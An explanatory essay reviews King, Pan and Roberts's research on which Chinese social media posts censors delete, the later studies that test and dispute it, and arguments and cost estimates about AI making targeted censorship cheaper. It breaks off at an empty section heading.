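# King, Pan and Roberts on Chinese Censorship, and What Their Findings Imply for Censorship by AI

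## The 2013 study: what Chinese censors deleted and what they left online

The Chinese government censors social media on a larger scale than any other state. In May 2013 King, Pan and Roberts, three political scientists at Harvard, published *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression*, the first large-scale measurement of which posts disappeared. They concluded that censors left most criticism of the government online, some of it savage, and deleted posts about events that could bring people together to act outside government control. Many observers had long assumed that the purpose was to silence criticism of the Communist Party. People did most of this work, reading posts one at a time, so the study is a baseline for asking what happens to censorship once AI can make the same judgements cheaply.

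### Who censors, and how

A Chinese internet user in 2011 could run into censorship at three points. First, the Great Firewall blocked whole foreign websites, such as Facebook. King and colleagues thought this did little to limit what people could say, since domestic substitutes such as RenRen offered much the same service. Second, keyword blocking stopped users from posting text that contained a banned word or phrase. Users got round it with puns, such as writing "river crab" for the similar-sounding official slogan "harmonious society". By 2021, however, the internet companies Baidu and Tencent were checking for such homophones, according to Batke and Edelson's *Service-Level Censorship*, written for the online magazine ChinaFile. Third, censors read the posts that had got through and removed those they objected to. Clever phrasing offers little protection against a human reader. The Harvard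 team set out to measure this deletion after publication.

Private companies did most of the deleting. Sun and Zhao's *Delegated Censorship* (2022) gives a name to this arrangement, in which companies censor under government orders and the threat of penalties. Batke and Edelson count a removal as this kind of censorship, rather than ordinary content moderation, only if the government asks for it, formally or informally, and the company would face real consequences for refusing. By the estimates that King and colleagues collected, a single site might employ up to 1,000 censors in 2011, and some 20,000 to 50,000 internet police and monitors worked alongside them.

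The legal duty goes back to a State Council decree, available in English as DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Management Measures* (2000). Article 16 requires a site that discovers banned content to stop its spread at once, keep the records and report it to the authorities. A commercial site that fails to do so can lose its licence. Fines for failing to remove illegal content rose on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins in *China's Cybersecurity Law Amendments Increase Penalties, Broaden Extraterritorial Enforcement* (2026).

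Article 15 of the decree forbids nine kinds of content, including anything that harms "national honour and interests" and rumours that disturb social order. The list is so broad that it could cover almost any complaint about the government, so no one can tell from the law which complaints the censors actually remove.

### Why a crowd might worry a government more than a critic

People who dislike their government tend to hide it while the opposition looks weak. Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, turned this observation into a model of revolutions that nobody saw coming. Each person in the model weighs the rewards and punishments that follow from a public stand against the discomfort of professing a view they do not hold. Let x measure someone's private preference, from 0 (keep the present government) to 1 (replace it), and let S be the share of society, weighted by influence, that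 this person expects to side with the opposition. The person joins the opposition in public when

F(S) + N(x) > f(1 − S) + N(1 − x)

F is the social reward for backing the opposition, and f is the social reward for backing the government. Each grows with the size of its camp. N is the satisfaction of being honest, which grows as a person's public position gets closer to their private view. When S rises, the left side goes up and the right side goes down, so people with milder grievances join the opposition, which raises S again. A slight increase in the opposition's apparent size can start a bandwagon. Kuran's main example is Iran, where a CIA study found the Shah's position very secure 16 months before the monarchy fell.

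The same thing happened in East Germany in 1989. Leipzig residents demonstrated on thirteen consecutive Mondays, and turnout peaked at more than 300,000 on 6 November, a few days before the Berlin Wall fell (Lohmann 1997, *Why Did the East Germans Rebel?*). An earlier article, *The Dynamics of Informational Cascades* (Lohmann 1994), describes the marches as making hidden information about the regime public, after which the regime was no longer viable.

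If this is right, news of a protest can lead people to join it, whatever the writer thinks of the protesters. Someone who condemns a riot still tells readers that it is happening. King and colleagues drew on Kuran and Lohmann for this point, and inferred that a censor would find it difficult, perhaps impossible, to separate information about a protest from a call to join one.

### Two theories and the posts that tell them apart

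State critique theory holds that censors aim to remove criticism of the state, its leaders and its policies. The rival theory, collective action potential, holds that they aim to remove posts that could bring people together to act outside government control, or that discuss events that could do so. Under this theory, censors remove such posts whether they support or oppose the government.

If state critique theory is correct, censors should leave up a post that praises the authorities for their handling of a riot, since it improves the balance of opinion online. If censors instead care about collective action potential, they should delete the post because it spreads word of the riot. The predictions are reversed for a furious attack on a city government that mentions no gathering.

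Under both theories, censors would delete an angry post about a protest, which is the kind of deletion observers notice most readily. Earlier scholars had often named both criticism and mobilisation as the censors' targets, but they had no data to test the two explanations separately.

### Getting to the posts first

The Harvard team could collect posts before censors deleted them because its collection was automated and Chinese censorship was largely manual. Its software downloaded posts from 1,382 Chinese websites during the first half of 2011, then checked each post repeatedly to see whether it was still there. The team kept most of the engineering details private, but ran the software from many places around the world, including inside China. Sina's blog service supplied 59% of the posts, and many local forums, each with a small share, supplied much of the rest. The team left out Twitter-like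 services, where posts were too short for writers to express themselves fully.

The team could easily tell a deletion from a technical fault because a censored page carried a notice that the item did not exist, had been deleted or was under investigation, sometimes with a picture of two cartoon police officers called Jingjing and Chacha. The team also followed posts about a Shanghai subway crash and the fallen politician Bo Xilai in near real time, and found that censors made the great majority of the deletions within 24 hours of posting.

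The team chose 85 topic areas, each defined by keywords, because a random sample of all online posts would have contained too few on any one subject. They sorted the topics beforehand by expected political sensitivity into high (the dissident artist Ai Weiwei), medium (the one child policy) and low (an online game). The topics yielded 3,674,698 posts, from which the researchers drew 127,283 at random for closer analysis. Including other periods and some deeper collections, they gathered more than 11 million posts.

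Online discussion of a topic can stay steady for weeks and then jump when something happens. The team called such a jump a volume burst, and found 87 of them in 67 of the 85 topic areas. Their statistical test for a burst was nearly equivalent to selecting days when volume was more than three standard deviations above the rest of the six months. The researchers then read the posts in each burst, identified the real-world event behind it and classified that event as one of five types: collective action potential, criticism of the censors, pornography, government policies, and other news.

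Everything depends on how they applied the first label. An event had collective action potential if it met at least one of three conditions:

- it involved a protest or an organised crowd outside the internet;
- it related to individuals who had organised or incited collective action on the ground in the past;
- it related to nationalism, or nationalist sentiment, of a kind that had incited protest or collective action before.

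Two people familiar with Chinese politics applied the rules independently and agreed on 86 of the 87 events. They disagreed about an incident in which students threw shoes and eggs at Fang Binxing, the architect of the Great Firewall. It could count as collective action or as criticism of the censors, and King, Pan and Roberts chose the latter.

Agreement between coders shows that the rules are clear, but not that the categories are the right ones. The second condition is somewhat doubtful. It makes the arrest of Ai Weiwei a collective action event, but under state critique theory we would also expect censors to delete news of a famous critic's arrest. Sorting events therefore can't show which theory is right on its own. The decisive comparison is between supportive and critical posts about the same event.

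### Censorship magnitude

King, Pan and Roberts's main measure is censorship magnitude, the percentage of posts deleted inside a volume burst minus the percentage deleted outside it. To use invented numbers, suppose people write 1,000 posts on a topic in ordinary weeks and censors delete 40 of them, or 4%. Then a riot breaks out, people write 500 more posts in a few days, and censors delete 155 of those, or 31%. The censorship magnitude is 31 − 4 = 27 percentage points.

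Subtracting the ordinary rate removes whatever the censors do to a topic all the time. It also makes the test demanding, because during a burst the censors have more posts to read, less time, and little or no warning. In the study, King and colleagues put the ordinary rate at 3% to 5% in most topics. Harvard Magazine's *Harvard team probes Chinese censorship of social media*, an account of a talk King gave in September 2013, gives 10% to 15%.

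### What disappeared

Censors deleted about 13% of posts across all topics and days. They deleted 16% of posts in topics the researchers had rated in advance as low in sensitivity, 17% in medium topics and 24% in high ones. That difference is surprisingly small if censors were targeting sensitive subjects as such.

The pattern was much clearer when posts were sorted by event. Mean censorship magnitude was 27% for events with collective action potential, −1% for government policies and −4% for other news. The negative values mean that censors deleted a slightly smaller share of posts than usual during discussion of new policies and other news. Protests in Inner Mongolia after a coal truck driver killed a Mongol herder, riots by migrant workers in Zengcheng, and the arrest of Ai Weiwei had some of the highest magnitudes. A rise in power prices and speculation that the government might reverse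 the one child policy also set off bursts of posts, but deletion stayed low during both.

A few collective action events also scored low, including a protest about ethnic stereotypes in the film *Kung Fu Panda 2*. King, Pan and Roberts say that such events had little potential to grow. This is plausible, but they offered the explanation after seeing the numbers.

For the comparison of valence the team needed to know what share of critical posts and what share of supportive posts the censors had removed. Nobody could read them all. Native speakers instead sorted a small set by hand, and a statistical method that King had developed earlier with Daniel Hopkins used that set to estimate the mix of categories in the rest. The researchers ran it once on the deleted posts and once on the survivors, and then turned the result around with Bayes' theorem:

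P(deleted | critical) = P(critical | deleted) × P(deleted) ÷ P(critical)

They did this for three collective action events (Ai Weiwei's arrest, the Inner Mongolia protests, and bombings in Fuzhou by a man angry about housing demolition) and for three subjects without collective action potential (the one-child policy, corruption policy and rising food prices). The table shows the approximate averages beside the two predictions.

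| Kind of post | State critique theory | Collective action potential | Share deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical, about a collective action event | Delete | Delete | About 80% |
| Supportive, about a collective action event | Leave | Delete | About 80% |
| Critical, about policy or news | Delete | Leave | About 10% |
| Supportive, about policy or news | Leave | Leave | About 10% |

The theories make different predictions for the second and third rows, and both rows count against state critique theory. King, Pan and Roberts picked these six cases by hand, but posts drawn at random from all the volume bursts showed the same pattern. They found no significant difference between critical and supportive posts in either group of events. A small effect of valence could have gone undetected, but it would be far smaller than the gap of some 70 points between the two kinds of event.

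### Hard cases

After the meltdown at the Fukushima nuclear plant in March 2011, a rumour spread through Zhejiang province that the iodine in salt protects against radiation, and people rushed to buy salt. The rumour was false and had nothing to do with the government, yet censors deleted posts about it heavily, and much more so on local websites than on national ones. State critique theory cannot explain this, because the posts did not criticise the state. Officials could have wanted to stop a false health rumour for its own sake, and the decree of 2000 bans rumours that disturb public order. But the difference between local and national sites favours King, Pan and Roberts's reading that censors were worried about a crowd forming in one place at the prompting of someone other than the state.

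The Fuzhou bombings are the clearest example. One writer condemned the bomber's "extreme act of retribution", praised the government for protecting residents during demolitions, and added that compensation had risen faster than inflation. Censors quickly removed the post. They also took down every post on a local site in Wenzhou that supported Chen Fei, an environmental campaigner who had the central government's backing but also a record of organising people.

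Censors left some harsh criticism of the government and the Communist Party online. One post called the government of Yulin, a city in Shaanxi province, "shameless with greed" and said that its officials all kept mistresses. Another accused the Party of having broken a promise of constitutional democracy for 60 years, and mentioned the Tiananmen Square crackdown. King, Pan and Roberts say they have thousands more posts like these, too many for censors to have missed by accident.

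Pornography and criticism of the censors did not fit the pattern. Censors deleted posts on both topics at a high rate throughout the six months, so the rate did not climb further when the volume of posts jumped. The pornography exception matters less, because many governments restrict pornography for reasons unrelated to protest. Criticism of the censors is harder to reconcile with the pattern. The people who ran the system let the public attack any leader and any policy except themselves and their own work, and on this one subject state critique theory correctly predicts what they deleted.

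### A rule about events

King and colleagues hypothesised that censors looked at whether a post concerned an event with collective action potential. If it did, they would delete it, along with everything else on the subject. The short version of the finding, that China allows criticism and forbids mobilisation, is easy to misread as a claim that censors examined each post for its power to mobilise. King and colleagues thought readers would seldom agree on such a judgement.

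When riots broke out in Zengcheng, for example, a censor might have searched for the town's name and read the results to separate posts about the riots from posts about the local lychee harvest. Most of the posts that survived such bursts shared only a keyword with the event. King, Pan and Roberts added that no known machine method could sort posts this accurately.

The rule protected criticism only if it concerned a matter over which people had not yet gathered in protest. An altercation between security staff and a pregnant woman started the riots in Zengcheng, and a resident who criticised the staff online would very probably have had the post deleted. Since anger at officials often brings people into the street, censors removed a good deal of criticism just when it mattered most to the people making it.

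### What the data leave out

The study covers only posts that were published and that the team's software collected before censors deleted them. It leaves out whatever people decided not to write, as well as posts stopped by automated review, which in 2013 mostly meant software that matched keywords and held posts for inspection before publication. King, Pan and Roberts studied automated review in an experiment published in 2014. The 2013 study also doesn't measure arrests, violence against bloggers or the threat of either. The authors thought fear, and the silence it produces, was probably the most important of these omissions, and they granted that the government was likely to be most interested in the conversations they could not see. A low deletion rate on a subject may therefore mean that officials tolerate discussion of it, or that the people with the most dangerous things to say about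 it stay quiet.

The record of deletions can reveal more than the censors intended. In an appendix, King, Pan and Roberts examined three events that the news media had not foreseen. For each, they projected the deletion trend forward from five days before the event and compared the projection with what happened. By the day police arrested Ai Weiwei, the deletion rate for posts about him was more than twice the projected rate of about 10%. Deletions fell sharply before a surprise agreement with Vietnam over the South China Sea. They also departed from the trend before Bo Xilai demoted a senior lieutenant in February 2012. As the researchers acknowledged, three cases examined after the fact prove little, but they fit the idea that censors receive orders from people who know what is coming.

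King and colleagues suggested that an authoritarian government might put up with so much abuse because it learns from it. As long as the anger stays scattered, angry posts show the leadership which policies people hate and which local officials are stealing. Lorentzen (2014), in *China's Strategic Censorship*, reached a similar position using a formal model. In the model, a regime gains from letting journalists investigate lower-level officials because their reporting improves government, but it risks a coordinated uprising if the reports reveal that discontent is widespread. Under some conditions, the regime does best to permit such reporting and adjust the amount to the level of social tension. Chinese leaders may not reason this way. King and colleagues offered their suggestion as speculation, and a record of which posts censors deleted cannot show what anyone in government learned from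 the ones they left up.

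## Tests of the finding from 2014 to 2025

The 2013 study missed any posts that automated review had stopped, and it could not rule out that posts about protests differed from posts about policy in some way the researchers had not measured. King, Pan and Roberts (2014) dealt with both problems in *Reverse-engineering censorship in China* by writing the posts themselves.

### An experiment with 1,200 posts

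The team opened two accounts on each of 100 Chinese social media sites. These were 97 leading blog sites, which carried 87% of the country's blog posts, and the top three Twitter-like services. In each of three rounds between April and July 2013, every account submitted two posts, for a total of 1,200. Native speakers wrote each post by hand after reading real posts on the same subject, including some that censors had deleted.

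Four of the events in the experiment had collective action potential:

- the funeral of a Tibetan woman who had set herself on fire in protest, which drew demonstrators;
- a land dispute in the village of Panxu, where residents smashed police cars and seized the local Party secretary;
- a clash between Uyghurs and police in Xinjiang that left 24 people dead;
- the release of an album by Ai Weiwei about his imprisonment.

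The comparison posts covered eight other news topics, such as a rental tax, fines for driving through yellow lights and the investigation of a vice-governor of Sichuan.

Each account was used to post about one protest and one policy. Random assignment determined whether its posts supported the government on the protest and criticised it on the policy, or the reverse. The same people wrote the posts for all four combinations and used the same keywords, so neither style nor vocabulary could explain a difference in deletion.

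Censors were about 20 to 40 percentage points more likely to remove a post if it concerned a collective action event. Whether the post supported or criticized the government made almost no difference. The estimated effect of supporting the government was positive for six of the 12 subjects and negative for the other six, and nearly all the estimates were statistically indistinguishable from zero.

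This is much better evidence than the 2013 comparison, but the researchers could randomly assign only posts to accounts, not collective action potential to events. They chose four events with that potential from the news, so its effect can't be separated from the effects of anything else that set those events apart, such as ethnic conflict or a dissident's name.

### What the software held back

Automated review was far more common than the 2013 study could have shown. Of the 100 sites, 66 held at least some posts for inspection. These sites held 40% of all the posts the team submitted and never published 63% of those they held, so about a quarter of the team's posts were blocked before the public could read them.

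Yet automated review explained almost none of the gap between protest posts and policy posts, because human censors made the distinction by reading the posts. King and colleagues estimated that 0.3 percentage points of the gap arose because software had held more of the protest posts (95% confidence interval −0.7 to 1.6).

The software did badly because it matched words. The terms most closely associated with review included "masses", "government", "corruption" and "go on the streets", which appear as readily in praise as in complaints. Posts applauding a new anti-corruption policy used the word "corruption" more often than posts attacking it, so the software held more of them for review. Government-run sites relied on review most heavily. The researchers' explanation is that an employee there could lose their job at once for letting a protest post through, whereas a private site wants as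 many posts as possible to attract users.

To learn how the tools worked, the team also built a social media site inside China and kept it closed to the public. It bought a web address, rented server space and installed one of the country's most popular forum packages. The software came with review switched off. The owner could hold posts for review by keyword, user record, IP address or forum, and could delete them in batches. The supplier's support staff, whose job was to answer customers' questions, readily explained how to satisfy the government.

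They advised hiring two or three censors for every 50,000 users. King and colleagues estimated from this that Chinese firms employed between 50,000 and 75,000 censors, not counting those in government. That estimate implies about 1.25 billion users, roughly twice the number of people online in China at the time, so it presumably counts many people once for each site they used. It also assumes that firms followed the advice. The figure is therefore useful mainly as a rough order of magnitude.

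### How far the definition stretches

Nobody gathered in the street over Ai Weiwei's album, and it counts as a collective action event only because of his record as an organiser. A critic could fairly object that the definition is too loose. His arrest raised the same doubt in the 2013 study.

The experiment included two events that the researchers placed just outside the definition. One was the march in Hong Kong on 1 July 2013, when 30,000 people by the police count, or 430,000 by the organisers' count, called for democracy and the resignation of the city's leader. The other was an online protest in which people posted photographs of themselves holding copies of a sign. The activist Ye Haiyan had held the original outside a school in Hainan to denounce its principal, who was under investigation for taking six pupils to a hotel. The estimated effect on censorship was close to zero in both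 cases.

The Hong Kong result fits poorly with state critique theory, under which we would expect censors to remove news of a march against a leader whom Beijing supported. But it does less to answer the charge of elasticity. The written definition covers protest or organised crowds "outside the Internet" and is not limited to the mainland, so it would also have fitted the opposite result, in which censors deleted the Hong Kong posts. King and colleagues say they expected no effect, which is reasonable, but they based that expectation on their judgement of which crowds worry Beijing rather than on the written definition.

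They also looked for bursts of discussion that included a sensitive name but did not involve a protest. Censors deleted 12% of posts about a viral love story set in Lhasa, 10% of those mocking a government office in Xinjiang for its 54-character name, and 6% of those about artists and their cats, including Ai Weiwei's. A sensitive name was evidently not enough to trigger mass deletion. These cases were an easy test for the finding, though, because a censor trying to remove criticism would also have left the love story and the cats alone.

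### Distraction and friction

Deleting posts is only one way to keep people from gathering around a grievance. In *How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction*, King, Pan and Roberts (2017) studied posts that government workers write while posing as ordinary citizens. They found 43,757 such posts in leaked emails from the Internet Propaganda Office of Zhanggong, a district of about 470,000 people in Jiangxi province. From these they extrapolated that government workers write about 448 million a year nationwide.

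Almost none of these writers' posts argued with anyone, although journalists, most scholars, and King, Pan and Roberts themselves had believed that the writers argued with the government's critics. Most of the posts cheered for China or celebrated the Party's revolutionary history, and their timing showed that they were highly coordinated. King and colleagues infer that the purpose is to draw attention away from events and discussions that could lead to collective action. They extrapolated the national total from a single district, so it is less certain than the finding about what the posts contained.

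In her 2018 book *Censored*, Roberts developed the related idea of friction, which is censorship that makes information take more time or money to reach without making it unreachable. Anyone determined enough can buy software that gets round the Great Firewall, but most people never look for the sites it blocks. On this account, a censor can leave some posts about a riot online and may only need to keep people with a mild interest in the subject from coming across them.

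### Protest posts that survived

In *The Political Economy of Social Media in China*, Qin, Stromberg and Wu searched 13.2 billion posts from 2009 to 2013 on Sina Weibo, the country's leading microblog. They found more than 2.5 million posts in a category they labelled protest and 382,000 in one for riots and other violent conflicts with the authorities. They used these figures to challenge the 2014 article's unqualified statement that people who write about an ongoing protest "will be censored".

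Qin and colleagues read a random sample of the protest posts and found that only 1.9% concerned a protest then under way, which comes to about 48,000 posts in the full collection. The rest included general remarks and comments on past events. The collection also contains some posts that censors later removed, because the company that supplied the data downloaded posts from the most followed users at least daily and from the least followed about once a week.

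The pattern of missing events also supports King, Pan and Roberts. Qin's team checked whether each of several hundred known events had left any trace on Weibo on the day and in the area it took place. Eight strikes, 37 protests and 60 violent conflicts had left none, compared with only two of 44 anti-Japan demonstrations, which the government had approved. The study does refute the absolute wording of King, Pan and Roberts's claim, because a difference of 20 to 40 percentage points in the chance of deletion leaves many posts online.

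Qin and colleagues suggest that a government might tolerate that partly because officials who delete all talk of a coming strike also lose their warning of it. They found that the number of Weibo posts about protests and strikes helped to predict where such events would happen the next day, while newspaper coverage did not.

### Which criticism censors tolerate

Other researchers accept that censors target collective action but dispute the claim that criticism makes no difference to whether a post is censored. In *Consultation and Selective Censorship in China*, Gueorguiev and Malesky (2019) point out that many posts in the 2013 sample coincided with campaigns in which the government had asked the public to criticise its policy proposals. Censors had reason to leave such criticism alone, so their leniency is little evidence of how they treat criticism the government did not ask for. After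 reanalysing the 2013 study's aggregate data and examining censorship directives, they call for "a more conservative version" of the thesis.

Their objection weakens the evidence that censors tolerate criticism of policy, but it doesn't apply to the other half of the 2013 result, that censors deleted posts praising the government's handling of protests. Some of the criticism in the 2014 experiment was also plainly uninvited. One topic was the case of a well-known army performer's son who was accused of taking part in a gang rape, which led people to speculate that his father's connections would protect him.

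Shao (2018), in *The Dilemma of Criticism*, separates two kinds of complaint. A performance challenge blames the government for failing to provide things such as clean air or decent schools. A political challenge questions the Party's right to rule, or damages people and institutions close to its core. In 2015, Shao asked 59 Chinese journalists and editors to rate the sensitivity of invented news stories from 1 (anyone may report it) to 7 (no coverage survives). Each respondent saw one randomly chosen version of a story. In one story, for instance, the corrupt official was either a provincial department director or a central government minister.

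Collective action raised the rating by 1.50 points and a political challenge by 1.26. A performance challenge had no significant effect on its own, but raised the rating when the story also contained a strong political challenge. If these journalists are right, the 2013 finding holds for complaints about bad government but not for attacks on one-party rule.

Shao also argues that three of the four protest events in the 2014 experiment challenged one-party rule, so the experiment could not separate the effect of that challenge from the effect of protest. The fourth event, Panxu, was a quarrel with local officials over land. Posts about it also showed a substantial effect, which a challenge to one-party rule cannot easily explain. The survey also has weaknesses: it had few respondents, most of them worked for commercial news outlets, and they were guessing what censors would do.

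King, Pan and Roberts present less evidence on attacks against the system itself than on anything else. In August 2013 they collected 9,850 blog posts about political reform and found many uncensored ones that called for multiparty competition. They gave examples but did not compare deletion rates for posts on either side.

Arefi and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing Post Deletion in Sina Weibo*, found that sentiment was the only indicator of deletion that held across the topics they studied, with negative posts more likely to be deleted. Sentiment is a poor measure of whether a post supports or criticizes the government, though. A negative post may mourn the victims of a fire without blaming anybody, or support the government by attacking protesters.

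### Who is speaking

Censors can also consider who wrote a post. Gallagher and Miller (2021), in *Who not what*, studied work logs leaked by a former employee of Sina Weibo. According to the employee, as reported in China Digital Times' *Documents Show How Weibo Filters Sensitive News*, the logs contain most of the internal orders that Weibo's censorship departments issued between April 2011 and late 2014. Some entries were orders to delete or hide posts, and others were orders to report users to the authorities.

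Gallagher and Miller used the entries from 2012 to test what predicted an instruction to report someone. References to the user's influence mattered most. When a rumour spread that the television host Yang Lan had taken American citizenship, for example, staff had orders to delete the posts of "small users" and report the "big users". Extreme language, wide reposting and an inciting tone also raised the odds of such an instruction. Whether the subject was collective action, the government or local corruption made no significant difference.

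This result does not contradict the 2013 finding, because reporting a person to the state is a different act from deleting a post. Some individual entries are harder to reconcile with that finding. During a taxi strike in Hangzhou in August 2012, managers allowed news of the strike to circulate and told staff to hide only posts that incited people or appealed to other cities. That order is consistent with a fear of crowds but not with a rule of deleting everything about an event. It also required censors to judge each post by its power to mobilise people, which King, Pan and Roberts had thought people could seldom do consistently.

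In a 2025 study for ChinaFile, Batke and Edelson treat preventing collective action as a tactical aim within a larger one. Gallagher and Miller describe one possible larger aim, which is to stop any person or group outside the Party from building authority that could rival the Party's. They cite the April 2018 closure of Neihan Duanzi, a joke and video site that rarely carried criticism or calls to protest. Its users had begun to meet offline and to recognise one another by honking their car horns in code.

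King, Pan and Roberts could also claim this case as support, since in their theory censors fear strangers who organise themselves in the street. The disagreement is largely about timing. Their rule concerns events that are already drawing a crowd, or easily could, while Gallagher and Miller describe a government that acts against a community years before it might become dangerous.

### Whether practice changed under Xi

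In *Reverse Engineering Chinese Government Information Controls*, the slides for an October talk, King (2024) still marked "stop collective action" as the right account of the censors' goal and "stop criticism of the state" as the wrong one. But the team's deletion data come from 2011, under Hu Jintao, and 2013, Xi Jinping's first year as president. King, Pan and Roberts noted in 2017 that censorship varied by platform, by place and over time.

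Chinese censorship was already changing when these tests began. Tai (2014), in *China's Media Censorship*, examined 1,403 leaked directives to the news media and found that, over the years, propaganda officials banned fewer reports and told outlets how to handle more of them. Censorship also appears to be spreading to matters that neither theory covers. Poliscidata's *Censoring the Small Stuff* summarises Zirui Yang's argument that citizens come to accept censorship as normal when it extends beyond clear political threats.

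Posts about Xi can be roughly compared across the years. On 28 December 2013 he bought a meal at a steamed bun shop in Beijing, where he queued and carried his own tray. The visit set off a volume burst in which people also brought up corruption, house prices and the absence of elections. King and colleagues collected 82,280 posts before censors reached them. They estimated that censors deleted 18% of the posts critical of Xi, 14% of the supportive ones and 21% of those that only described the visit. The margins of error for critical and supportive posts overlap, so there is no sign that censors singled out the critics. All three rates are higher than those for the bursts about Lhasa, Xinjiang and the artists' cats, so censors may have been reducing discussion of Xi in general.

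In September 2025 a live microphone at a military parade in Beijing picked up Xi and Vladimir Putin discussing organ transplants and the possibility of living to 150. Censors suppressed the jokes that followed, although no crowd was forming. The jokes were about the leader's lifespan, a pointed subject in a country that had abolished presidential term limits in 2018. Shao's distinction, unlike the 2013 rule, predicts that censors would suppress them.

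The episode is a counterexample to the claim in the 2014 article that people may say "whatever they like about the state, its leaders, or their policies". It is weak evidence of a change under Xi, because censors had removed some harmless remarks about him years earlier. Shao mentions a schoolchild's letter advising Xi to watch his weight, which soon vanished from the Chinese internet. Reports of missing jokes also don't show the deletion rate, or whether censors also removed admiring posts about Xi's longevity. The comparison between admiring and mocking posts counted against state critique theory in the bun shop case. To make the same comparison for 2025, someone would have had to collect the posts before censors deleted them.

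## What changes when AI does the censor's work

In 2013 censors had to read posts to tell those about riots in Zengcheng from those about its lychees because, as King and colleagues noted, no known machine method could do it as accurately. If a machine can now do this for a fraction of a cent per post, a government could apply the 2013 rule in places where it could never afford human readers. Some writers conclude that authoritarian governments will last longer as a result.

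### From matching words to reading posts

In *CASM*, Zhang and Pan (2019) found that keywords had limits when they searched Weibo for posts about real protests. They started with 50 words common in such posts, but one of them, "protest", also appeared in complaints like "My stomach is protesting; I'm so hungry".

To get past this, they trained two neural networks, one for text and one for photographs, on examples that people had labelled. Another classifier separated posts about an actual event from posts on similar subjects. From about 9.5 million posts written between 2010 and mid-2017, the system picked out 508,707 that probably discussed a street protest. Within six years of the 2013 study, Pan had helped to automate something close to the censor's judgement. But the system needed many examples, and a large share of them came from two Chinese activists who had spent three years compiling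 a daily list of protests.

A language model makes most of that preparation unnecessary. It learns from text how the words around a term change its meaning, so it treats "Zengcheng" beside "lychee" differently from "Zengcheng" beside "police". *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021) pointed out that such models can identify a type of text from only a few samples, and warned that this could make targeted censorship cheaper. With a current model, an operator can describe a riot in a sentence or two and ask for every post about it, whichever side the writer takes.

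The 2013 rule suits a machine well because it concerns events. A model can take over reading posts, but someone still has to decide whether an event is dangerous.

Early attempts to predict deletions went less well. *Findings of the NLP4IF-2021 Shared Tasks on Fighting the COVID-19 Infodemic* (Shaar, Alam and colleagues, 2021) describes a contest to guess which of a set of Weibo posts from late 2018 the censors had removed. The only team to enter used a pre-trained language model and got 64% right, compared with about 50% for always giving the same answer. An older and simpler network, using measures such as readability and idiom, had reached 80%. The task was in one respect harder than a censor's job, because the models had no information about which events the censors were watching.

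### From cheap reading to longer rule

The argument that AI censorship will prolong authoritarian rule has five steps:

1. A government lasts longer if it can stop its opponents from coordinating.
2. Deleting the posts that help people coordinate, while leaving the rest, takes judgement in context.
3. AI supplies that judgement cheaply.
4. Governments can therefore extend targeted deletion to private messages, images, small websites and countries that could not pay thousands of readers.
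5. Authoritarian rule therefore lasts longer.

Part of this argument appears in Karpa, Klarl and Rochlitz (2021), *Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data*, which builds on the 2013 and 2014 studies. They start from the problem that a government that censors everything comes to depend on what local officials and the security services choose to tell it. In their reading, the 2013 finding shows how China avoids this problem, because the criticism that censors leave online keeps the central government informed. They argue that deep learning has since made censorship cheaper, more sophisticated and harder to notice or evade. They also expect a feedback loop in which surveillance produces data, the data improves AI, and better AI improves both surveillance and censorship.

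*Taxonomy to Regulation* (2024) calls the final step "lock-in", when mass surveillance and censorship have made a regime self-reinforcing. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) makes the more modest claim that AI extends the reach and lowers the cost of authoritarian practices that predate it.

An economic model that King and colleagues cited in 2013 helps to show why cost matters. In the economist Chris Edmond's model, as they summarise it, a growing number of information sources is bad for a regime unless the regime has economies of scale in controlling them. In other words, the cost per source has to fall as the number of sources rises. A simple formula, which is not Edmond's own, illustrates the condition. Suppose that controlling n sources costs F + mn, where F is the cost of setting up the system and m is the cost of adding one more source. The average cost is then

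F/n + m

When every website needs its own human readers, each additional website adds a large cost, so the average cost per website stays high. If all websites can use the same AI model, each one adds little, and the average keeps falling as their number grows. King, Pan and Roberts thought that China already had economies of scale because it made internet companies do most of the work. That arrangement moved the cost onto the companies, whereas AI could reduce it.

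AI could also remove a weakness of relying on human censors, whose interests may differ from the government's. In Truex's *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?*, a 2026 interview with Pan and Roberts, Roberts says that the need to recruit, train and monitor such people used to limit governments. A former Sina Weibo employee, for example, leaked the company's censorship logs. Human censors also have to learn about things the government wants everyone to forget. Batke and Edelson's *The Locknet* (2025) quotes a platform employee whose training on banned religious groups consisted of a slide show without photographs, which the company took away as soon as it ended. If a model read the posts, fewer people would need such training.

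### A cost comparison

The forum-software supplier in the 2014 study recommended two or three censors for every 50,000 users. Take a site of that size with three censors, and assume that:

- each censor costs $10,000 a year;
- every user writes one post a day;
- a person can read five posts a minute for eight hours a day, with no days off;
- a model processes 1,000 tokens (fragments of words) per post, including its instructions, at $0.10 per million tokens.

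| Arrangement | Posts read per day | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Three censors | 7,200 | $30,000 |
| Enough people to read everything (21) | 50,000 | $210,000 |
| A model that reads everything | 50,000 | About $1,800 |

The three censors can read only about one post in seven, so they depend on keyword searches or users' complaints to choose which ones. The model covers every post for about 6% of their cost. It is cheaper than the three censors up to a price of about $1.64 per million tokens, and cheaper than 21 readers up to about $11.50. A large model that reasoned at length about each post could cost more than people do, so a site would probably run a small model on everything and use the large one only for doubtful cases.

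The model's mistakes add to the cost. When Zhang and Pan read 20,000 randomly chosen Weibo posts, they found one about a real protest. At that rate, the imaginary site would receive two or three such posts a day. If the model flagged those but also wrongly flagged 1% of the others, they would be mixed in with 500 harmless ones. One person could check all the flagged posts in under two hours.

Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, consider false alarms a much more serious obstacle. In their example, a system that is 99% accurate scans a million people, of whom ten are real threats, and wrongly flags thousands. Checking every alert by hand would remove the speed that made AI attractive, and acting without checks would turn innocent people against the government. The arithmetic is right, but false alarms matter far more for arrests than for deletions, because people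 have a serious grievance if the police wrongly detain them but can write another post if a harmless one is deleted.

Using AI for censorship may save China only a modest amount. *Reverse Engineering Chinese Censorship* (King, 2014) estimated that government and companies employed about 200,000 censorship workers, which at $10,000 each comes to $2 billion a year. *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* (Law, 2026) gives an estimate of $198.5 billion for China's domestic security spending in 2019. A poorer government that never had a large censorship workforce has more to gain.

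The models that sort posts can also write them, and Pan says in the interview with Truex that she does not know whether sorting will become cheaper overall once there is so much more to sort.

### Who moderates posts now

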